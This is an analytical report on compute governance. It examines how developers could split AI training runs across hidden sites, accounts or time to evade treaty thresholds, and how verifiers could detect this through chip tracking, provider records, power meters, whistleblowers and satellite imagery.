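The recent pace looks slower than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and their reports appeared 15 months apart, which is closer to fivefold a year. A public run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B at the faster rate, or nearly two years after it at the slower rate. Either date matters more to a verifier than when these projects catch up with the frontier, because legal thresholds do not rise as the frontier moves.

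### The cost of a hidden network

No public run has approached 10²⁵ FLOP on nodes of 16 chips, so estimates of what a determined evader could do come from simulation. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and used it to find the cheapest hardware for each FLOP total. He assumed a well-funded developer, nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents, internet connections of 100 megabits per second and up to two years of training. The costs cover hardware but not buildings, electricity or staff. For comparison, the table also gives the number of chips that would reach the same total in two years at one site, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

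| Total to pass | Nodes | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Hardware cost | Worth in ordinary training | Chips needed at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,300 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,000 |

An evader needs only two nodes for the smallest run, 10²⁴ FLOP, because one node at 40 per cent utilisation falls just short of that total in two years. Splitting a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes nearly three times as many chips as training at a single site, and splitting a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes almost 40 times as many.

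### Why the largest run is worth so little

Rahman applies two discounts and calculates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run produces a model only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

One discount is for the training efficiency lost by splitting the run. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while the sites work alone, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. The loss from averaging grows with the number of copies, shrinks as the model gets larger, and makes up most of the penalty in most of the runs analysed. Longer gaps between exchanges add another 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing the updates adds about 1 per cent. In the 34-node run, the three effects together waste 63 per cent of the operations.

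These estimates draw on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which studies how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Epoch AI calculated from its results that going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a third. If that pattern continues to 10,000 nodes, a run would need six times as much FLOP as an ordinary one.

The second discount is for making the model too small. Each amount of computation has a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of data, which researchers call the Chinchilla rule after the DeepMind model that established it. When each site holds a complete copy of the model, the memory at one site limits the model's size. An evader with more computation can then only feed more data to the same small model, which learns less and less from it. Spreading each copy over several sites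 allows a larger model, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results at every step. This is slow over the internet and requires compression that degrades the training further.

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the cheapest network spreads each copy of the model over two sites. Under the table's assumptions, its 75,300 chips could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations in two years. Rahman's figures imply that they perform only about 2.5 × 10²⁶, so they must be idle more than 90 per cent of the time, waiting for data. The damage from splitting reduces those operations to the equivalent of 10²⁶. The model is also much too small, so it sees 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size, which cuts the equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵.

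Spending beyond the middle row therefore brings little improvement. An evader who spends $3.8 billion instead of $31 million gets a little over three times the effective training for about 124 times the money. Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier, but his own figures do not support this well. By those figures, his largest run is worth about as much as GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a third of GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵. He notes that the second discount is too harsh when the mismatch is modest, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but a 51-fold mismatch is not modest.

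A legal threshold counts every operation, whether or not it improves the model. A split run therefore reaches the limit with a weaker model than an efficient run would produce with the same compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the model may be only as good as one trained efficiently with much less, and a verifier who sees only the hardware cannot tell how good it is.

### Two years or six months

The runs in the table are stretched as well as split, since Rahman allows the evader the 740 days of his treaty case. He accepts that evaders might choose shorter runs to limit the risk of discovery over time, but argues that his configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months.

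This is true of the larger networks measured against the MIRI draft. In six months the 34 nodes would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the draft's ban threshold. But the cheapest network for each threshold would fall short of it in that time, because a quarter of the time gives about a quarter of the computation.

In Rahman's equations, how much splitting degrades the training depends on the network, not on how long the run lasts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six months therefore needs about the same network as one of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. Rahman's node counts and costs don't include the loss from training too small a model, which is lower in the shorter run because the same model sees only a quarter of the data. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the run that trained Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, he estimates 625 nodes and $441 million. Cutting the duration from two years to six months therefore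 raises the hardware cost of 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to about $450 million. By the same reasoning, 10²⁴ FLOP in six months would need eight or nine nodes and about $8 million, which many organisations could still afford.

Except at the lowest threshold, a verifier can make the split run far more expensive by making a two-year operation too risky.

### How far the estimates reach

Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. His results extrapolate from these to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the finding that split runs can cross the thresholds robust, but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP. The results are most sensitive for networks that spread each copy over several sites. Pessimistic assumptions about compression would reduce the useful training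 from 2,000 nodes by 49 per cent.

The Chinchilla rule is based on runs of up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a split run above that size could be better or worse than he estimates. He also assumes that the evader has enough good data, which at 10²⁶ FLOP means tens of trillions of different tokens (words or fragments of words). No one has yet assembled that much from the open web, and repeating data would lower the model's quality.

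The one test at larger scale, Covenant-72B, favoured the evader. It compressed its updates 146-fold with almost no loss, whereas the simulator had originally assumed 16-fold, and Rahman changed the assumption to 150-fold. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, well above the 16 billion of the earlier experiments, but it had only about 17 copies at a time, so it is weak evidence about the losses in a network of hundreds.

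### Whether splitting undermines compute governance

Rahman thinks splitting opens a gap in enforcement that is growing as research continues. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also lists distributed training among the main threats to rules based on compute. He points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check whether someone has split a run across reporting boundaries. Epoch AI concludes, more mildly, that decentralised projects set a minimum size for the models that rules dependent on large data centres can control.

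Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told *Transformer* that fears about splitting runs across sites are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Building many small data centres would cost millions or billions of dollars, and *Transformer* adds that connecting them would need large, visible fibre projects. Kryś and colleagues partly agree. They expect low-communication training to make splitting easier and detection harder, but it does not reduce the computation a model needs, so the companies with the most chips should keep their lead.

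The fibre argument has weakened since Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections. The cost argument depends on the threshold. Few organisations could hide $3.8 billion of hardware, and the resulting model would still be mediocre for the price. But many companies and nearly all governments could afford $31 million, and a wealthy individual could afford $1.6 million. Both sides can be right, because Heim and Pilz are discussing frontier models, while the draft agreement bans runs far below the frontier.

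Under an agreement, an evader would be limited by chips rather than money. The loss of 544 chips could be a small leak from a national supply, but losing 75,300 would require a serious failure of chip tracking. A split run also needs more chips than a single-site run to get the same result, so chip tracking is more effective against it than against a run hidden in one building.

### A limit on memory

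MIRI responded to Rahman's work by changing its definition of a cluster. The original draft counted only computing speed, so chips with a lot of memory for their speed could hold a large model and still fall below the limit. Rahman found that a node below the limit could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. The new definition also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

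This reduces the largest model that one unregistered node can hold from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader must then accept a model that is too small or spread each copy over several sites. Rahman estimates that matching the original model's quality would take about five times as many nodes. In an April 2026 blog post summarising the work before publication, MIRI estimated that the cost would nearly double. The paper, published in May, gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, from $31 million across 34 sites to $46 million across about 170. The later figure is safer for planning.

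Another $15 million is unlikely to deter an organisation that can spend $31 million, so the main benefit is the larger number of sites. Rahman expects the limit to burden few legitimate users, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers have well under 1,280 GB. But newer chips hold more. The eight B200s that each Covenant-72B contributor supplied have about 1,500 GB in total.

The change has much less effect at the two ends of his table. His cheapest networks for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already use nodes with no more than 1,280 GB, so the new limit would not raise their cost. The draft's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the amendment would not make the cheapest violation more expensive. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks a memory limit might be sufficient. If not, he suggests a lower size limit for unregistered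 clusters, which would require more intrusive tracking, or intelligence work aimed at the networks.

Limiting internet speeds is less promising. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about the same at average American household speeds as at 100 megabits per second. The cost rises to $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. To raise costs this much, a government would have to slow everyone's connection to a fraction of its present speed, which he considers politically impossible. He also rates monitoring internet traffic as very weak, because a node needs less than 40 megabits per second and most traffic is encrypted.

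### Staff, purchases and informants

Every site needs premises, electricity, chips, installation and repairs, all of which involve people who may talk and payments that someone may notice. A single hidden data centre can run with a small team, whereas a network has to repeat much of that work at every location. Rahman therefore considers whistleblower programmes well suited to detecting split runs. These programmes also work with existing chips, unlike tracking devices that manufacturers would have to build into new ones.

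Rahman proposes rewarding and protecting people who report unauthorised training runs. His model is the US securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

The more sites a run uses, the more likely it is that at least one will be reported. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1 per cent chance of producing a report during the run, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 2 per cent with two sites, 29 per cent with 34 sites, 82 per cent with the 170 sites that the memory limit would require, and nearly 100 per cent with 4,706 sites. Real sites are not independent, because one trusted crew could service many of them, so the number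 of people who know the secret may grow more slowly than the number of sites.

MIRI makes a stronger claim in a blog post. It assumes tens of thousands of nodes, each visited by technicians, and says it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician reports the network. But in Rahman's paper, a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs only a few dozen nodes, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs two. A handful of loyal employees might be enough for a network that small, so MIRI's argument, which depends on the number of people involved, is much weaker at that scale.

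Detection is weaker against governments than against private groups. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against companies and other private groups but low against states, because a programme in one country cannot easily reach or protect people inside another country's secret project. He considers spending on the scale of these networks easy to detect when the spender is a private company in a market economy, but a government can hide purchases in a classified budget.

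A report or a challenge inspection may uncover one site, and that site can lead to others. Its chips must exchange updates with the rest of the network, so there may be records of where the data goes. The sites may also share suppliers and staff. If the site holds a complete copy of the model, the model may be evidence, since 16 chips could not have trained it alone in the time available. Many networks also combine the updates at a central point. Kryś and colleagues note that developers are working towards fully peer-to-peer training, which has no such point, but that nobody had achieved it by 2025.

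A cluster of 16 chips is legal on its own, so an evader has a plausible defence until the verifier proves that the cluster is part of a larger run. MIRI expects an evader to deny this. Confirming a violation can therefore take longer than it would at a large hidden data centre, which is a violation in itself.

Splitting a run also makes it harder to stop. Closing one of 34 equal sites removes about 3 per cent of the chips, and with a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo the other 33 keep training. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network instead of visiting sites one at a time. Under this approach, a verifier who finds one site has to decide how long to watch it for links to the others while the run continues.

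## Splitting a run across intervals, accounts or providers

An evader who rents chips, or works at a site that inspectors already monitor, has to hide that many small jobs belong to one large run, rather than hide a building. The MIRI draft requires developers to report training above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s reach in 7.3 days. On those chips, an evader could split a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into slightly more than a hundred jobs of about a week each, all too small to require a report. Dividing a run into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring.

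The name "structured training" comes from banking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, compared splitting a training run with breaking up a bank transaction to avoid an automatic report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits that study with the term.

### The banking precedent

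American banks must report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A customer can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on several different days, and each deposit is lawful on its own. American courts disagreed about whether this was illegal until 1986, when Congress made it a crime to divide transactions in order to evade the report. The crime depends on the customer's purpose, so it applies even if the money was earned honestly, but someone who deposits $9,000 for ordinary reasons commits no offence.

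Banks catch structuring by adding up a customer's transactions across branches and by searching for repeated amounts just under the limit. They then file a suspicious activity report. Because every bank reports to FinCEN, the agency can connect deposits that no single bank would find odd. Small businesses that regularly deposit their takings can produce the same pattern. In 2014, after some of them had lost their savings to seizures, the IRS said it would generally stop seizing lawfully earned money in such cases.

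An agreement on AI could copy both the reporting requirement in US banking law and the ban on splitting transactions to avoid it. Inspectors who found a series of deliberately divided jobs could then confirm a violation without first proving that the total exceeded the limit, which would shorten the time to detection. But compute has no equivalent of FinCEN, the US agency that collects the banks' reports, and cloud companies in different countries do not report to a common body.

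### Sequential and parallel structuring

In sequential structuring, a run is split into consecutive pieces, each continuing from the weights saved by the last. Developers already save weights regularly so they can restart after a hardware failure. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move in about three hours. The method therefore needs no low-communication training and wastes almost no computation. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes it as the simplest and cheapest option for an evader, because only the logistics of the run change.

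In parallel structuring, several accounts or providers train pieces of the run at the same time, and the pieces exchange updates. This depends on low-communication training, which reduces quality as described in the previous section. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation. If the evader uses ten providers in turn, each supplies only 10²⁵ FLOP but has a customer using 32,000 chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. If the pieces run in parallel, both figures are low at every provider, and the remaining clue is the data that passes between the pieces.

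### How providers could add up the pieces

Seferis and Fist turn these clues into a procedure for cloud companies:

1. The provider compares each job with thresholds for total FLOP, for FLOP/s and for the bandwidth between machines. Any job that exceeds one of them counts as possible training. The threshold for the total is deliberately low, at 10²⁴ FLOP where the law sets 10²⁶, so that the pieces of a larger run are not ignored.
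2. For each customer, the provider adds up the possible training jobs that follow one another, over every interval of time.
3. It also adds up jobs that run simultaneously and exchange more than a set amount of data, and then combines the sequential and parallel jobs.
4. If any of these sums exceeds the legal total or a set rate, the customer is due for inspection.

The rate would be low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three to four years. Seferis and Fist assume developers want to finish within about 18 months, but their margin also covers runs of two to two and a half years, which an evader might choose under a treaty. They argue that disguising a job would not defeat the procedure, because a customer can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

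Seferis and Fist did not test the procedure on real or simulated records. They accept many false alarms, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training and that an unnecessary inspection does little harm. This is reasonable for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, where the rate limit is roughly 800 to 1,100 H100-equivalents at peak speed. For the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same formula gives 8 to 11. A standard server has eight chips, so the procedure would flag a large share of the people who rent AI chips. A verifier could ignore rates that last only a few days, but would then need another way to find short bursts.

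The data threshold is also out of date. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. They point out that tests of low-communication training had used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters, and that even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave plenty to detect. Since then, training of the much larger Covenant-72B has compressed updates 146-fold. If a run combined that compression with DiLoCo's 500 steps between exchanges, its traffic would be about 73,000 times lower than normal. Nobody has shown that the two work together at full strength, but a threshold a thousand times below normal traffic would miss such a run.

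### What providers would have to share

Most of the necessary records already exist. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers keep billing records of who their customers are, which chips they rent and for how long, and these records are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also measure power use and network traffic to keep their machines running properly. They do not look at customers' code, data or models.

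Seferis and Fist propose that each provider verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name. The code has to be the same at every provider so that the central body can add up the pieces of a split run. It also has to identify the real owner behind a front company. For parallel runs, Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. They expect this to be hard unless providers pool their information, and they think work on identity checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

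Pooling records across cloud providers faces legal obstacles. Details of a customer's training runs are commercially sensitive, and competing cloud companies that exchange them could breach antitrust law. Privacy law is another obstacle, as the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Ansari notes that provider records also omit data centres where the developer is its own provider. In January 2025 the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, which had started to make cloud companies identify foreign customers.

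Automatic classification of jobs cannot yet replace this exchange. Classifiers have told apart ten types of AI workload with 95 per cent accuracy, but this was on research data. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5 per cent error rate may be far too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion.

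Even complete sharing of providers' records would cover only rented chips. The 34-site network that Rahman estimates would cost $31 million uses its own hardware, so it would not appear in those records.

### What counts as one run

To add up the pieces of a split run, a verifier needs a rule for which pieces belong together. It could count each job separately, everything in one customer's account, everything a customer does in a moving period such as a year, or everything that has gone into a model's weights since training began, which means following the model's lineage. These rules give different results in four hard cases.

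**A lawful model that its developer trains further.** A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then continues with four jobs of 5 × 10²² each. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the threshold for the MIRI draft's general ban, although each later job is below the draft's post-training limit of 10²³. Counting each job separately misses this. The other counting rules catch it if the developer uses one account and the counting period is long enough.

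Existing laws tend to count compute across a model's lineage. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, say that Executive Order 14110 left the point unclear. They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several together, because it produces a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2 per cent, only when it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. Exempting smaller amounts spares developers who make minor adjustments, and it lets a model exceed a limit by at most 15 per cent.

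Pausing a run for six months doesn't lower its lineage count, because the weights keep everything they have learned. It doesn't lower an account count either, if the provider keeps old records. A count over a three-month period would miss the first half of the run, while a one-year count might include it. A limit per period, however long, only limits the rate of training, so an evader allowed 10²⁴ FLOP a year can reach 10²⁵ in ten years. To be useful, the period should be at least as long as the longest sensible run, which under a treaty means more than two years. Honest customers then have to account for unrelated work from years before.

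**Fine-tuning an open model.** Many openly released models have already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a strict lineage count, anyone who downloads one and trains it for a single step breaks the ban. A workable rule therefore needs a separate allowance for added compute, and proposals for its size differ widely. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the 15 per cent rule would allow 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 57 times the MIRI draft's allowance. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a similar threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for models trained with more than 10²⁶.

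Even the strictest of these would rarely affect ordinary users. One server with eight H100s does about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a week at half utilisation, a fortieth of the MIRI allowance. But if some forty strangers fine-tuned an open model in turn, each spending a week on such a server and starting from the last published version, the model would exceed the allowance even though each person had used only a small part of it. Giving each developer a separate allowance would protect them, but it would also let an evader split a run among forty front companies.

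**Two firms that merge weights.** Two firms start from the same public model, which took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Each trains its own copy with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and they average the resulting weights. Neither firm's model has had more than 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but the merged model has had 1.1 × 10²⁴. Detecting this requires a lineage count that includes both parents and counts their common ancestor once. Adding the two models' totals would count the ancestor twice and give 1.6 × 10²⁴.

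Seferis and Fist concede that their procedure fails if developers can train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because hardly any data passes between the jobs. Under a lineage rule, a hobbyist could create a prohibited model on a home computer, because averaging two downloaded models takes very little computing.

| Rule | Trained further | Six-month pause | Fine-tuned open model | Merged weights | Cost to honest users |
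|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per job | Missed | Missed | Counts each round alone | Missed | Very low |
| Per account | Caught if the account is the same | Caught if records last | Counts the customer's own rounds | Missed | Adds up unrelated projects, such as those of a whole university |
| Per period | Caught within the period | Caught if the period is long enough | Counts recent rounds | Missed | Burdens steady, heavy users |
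| Per lineage | Caught | Caught | Over the limit at once without an allowance | Caught if all parents count | Records must follow every model, including strangers' work |

Lineage is the best legal definition, but cloud providers can't apply it because they don't see the weights. They can measure account and period totals, so these are better as triggers for an inspection, at which the developer would have to document where its model came from. Ansari describes proof-of-training, in which the developer logs snapshots of the weights so that an inspector can repeat parts of the run. He rates it as still needing research.

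Lineage also becomes unclear when a developer uses an old model to train a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and that enlarging a trained model instead of training from scratch saves 20 to 76 per cent. They want regulators to include the saved compute in a model's total.

### Short intervals at monitored sites

Another way to divide a run in time is to use a large declared data centre. One with 3,840 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 hours. It could also spread those hours over 73 days, at one hour a day, and spend the other 96 per cent of its time on permitted work. Provider records do not help if the operator is the evader, so the verifier needs a measurement that the operator does not control.

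*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham published in October 2026, describes a power-meter test for training. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging data, about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls in step. Inference, which serves many users' requests at once, has no such steady rhythm. The method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, and searches for a rhythm that persists and changes only slowly. Engineers developed this kind of search for sonar, and astronomers have used it to look for gravitational waves.

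In tests on simulated facility power data, the method caught at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. An ordinary billing meter is far too slow, so the verifier would have to install its own meter.

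Kimpson and colleagues then simulated operators who knew how the method worked and tried to defeat it. Most disguises barely helped. The table gives results for the two most effective, each tested in 200 simulated 24-hour runs.

| | Disguise that hid most | Next most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
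| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra compute to reach the same result | 93% | 267% |

The figure of 93 per cent extra compute comes from training a model of 30 million parameters, and better tuning reduced it to 81 per cent. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so the extra compute needed at full scale could be quite different.

### Why the evidence adds up

A single window proves little. A day has 288 of them, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one, they calculate p, the share of 5,000 training-free windows that score at least as high, and convert it into

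e = 1 / (2√p)

They multiply these values together as the windows arrive and raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores as high as the top 1 per cent of windows without training has p = 0.01 and multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows are enough. A window with p above 0.25 reduces the product. Without training, the average value of e is 1, so the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the test raised three false alarms.

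Detection is slower than a simple calculation suggests because the windows of one run are not independent. If each window had an independent 27 per cent chance of exposing the run, 98 per cent of runs would be caught within an hour. The actual figure for the best disguise was 44 per cent, because some runs had a rhythm that the disguise hid well all day. Of the 26 runs that were still undetected at the end of the day, 25 showed no growth in evidence, so watching them for longer with this test would not have helped.

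Every simulated run was continuous, and nobody has measured how the test performs on training in short intervals. Its arithmetic suggests a weakness, because the product tends to shrink during windows without training. After an hour of training, 23 hours of permitted work would erase the evidence and leave the product very low when the next hour of training began. Restarting the product regularly would fix this but cause more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a simpler test that counts suspicious windows over a fixed time, which is probably better for short intervals. A day of permitted work produces about three suspicious windows, and an undisguised hour of training would add about 12. If false alarms are independent, the chance of 12 or more in a day of permitted work is around one in 20,000.

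The evidence has two larger limits. First, it is synthetic. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Second, the meter detects a periodic schedule, whatever causes it. Five simulated loads that were not training, including a stream of inference requests arriving at regular intervals, scored as training at least 97 per cent of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect, and the confirmation time starts at the alarm.

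Many declared sites will also be allowed to train below a threshold. Their lawful runs produce the same rhythm, and this method can't show how large a run is or whether today's session continues yesterday's. At those sites, the verifier still has to examine the saved weights and the developer's records to add up the sessions.

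## What can be detected at each size of site

A verifier can put a power meter only on a site it already knows about. Its chances of finding an undeclared site depend heavily on how many chips are inside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare two ways of finding sites of four different sizes. Physical detection uses a building's outward appearance, heat and power draw, while information gathering uses permits, sales records and people.

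The table covers a single site at decreasing sizes. Its counts of data centres are 70 per cent confidence intervals from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Similar facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of cooling towers or chillers around large halls | 110 to 225 data centres worldwide |
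| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

### Large sites

A 100 MW site draws as much power as about 100,000 American households. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Its analysts use free, low-resolution satellite images to spot cleared land and new buildings. They then buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, in which they can count the fans on each cooling unit. They use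 the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove, and from that the site's power and rough number of chips.

At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure, but it had used some of the same data to adjust the model. Overall, it estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If a site appears to need 29 days for a prohibited run, an error of that size means the run could take anywhere from 21 to 41 days. Uncertainty about which chips are inside widens that range.

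Misreading the type of cooling can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mainly in the United States. It says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

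These results also depend on clues that a secret project would try not to leave. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Once its analysts knew the county, they searched images of it for cleared land and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic for analysts to find without knowing roughly where to look. It says satellite images are better for following construction than for finding sites.

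Its example is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, but 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. At this size, nearly all the verifier's warning therefore comes before the chips are switched on. An evader who moves into an existing building gives much less warning.

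### The 10 MW finding

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but produce about 10 MW of heat. Removing that heat takes an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider a cooling-tower array beside a 2,000-square-metre building anomalous. A cooling plant much too large for its building is a stronger clue than a tower alone, since 3 per cent of a million buildings is 30,000.

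Their evidence that satellites can exploit this comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are not enough to show where detection fails. A program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the change from missing sites to detecting them could come anywhere in that range. The result above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many sites it covers. If there were ten, the program's true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If there were 30, it could be as low as 90 per cent.

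Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which matters more for a search than for a test on known sites. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false suspects for every million buildings searched. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, and recommend using satellites as a first filter whose results other evidence has to corroborate.

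A search for cooling equipment may also miss some sites well above 10 MW. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

The finding is about a site's power, so the corresponding number of chips depends on their age. Pilz and Heim estimate that a 10 MW site can hold about 8,000 H100s. At the efficiency of the largest new data centres, it can hold the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s.

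An evader who can wait could exceed most of the proposed limits without using more than 10 MW. Within Rahman's treaty limit of 740 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, or just under 10²⁷ with the newest chips, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Even perfect detection above 10 MW would therefore protect only the 10²⁷ limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. An evader could exceed the limits proposed in the MIRI draft or by Al Ramiah and colleagues at a much smaller site.

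### Below 10 MW

At 1,000 chips, a site no longer has cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same equipment. Central chillers serve only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings but 19 per cent of commercial floor space, so they are common on buildings of the size an evader might use.

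A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, whose outdoor cooling units look like normal air conditioning. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have similar equipment. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, including from the side, but they still photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can bar them from its airspace.

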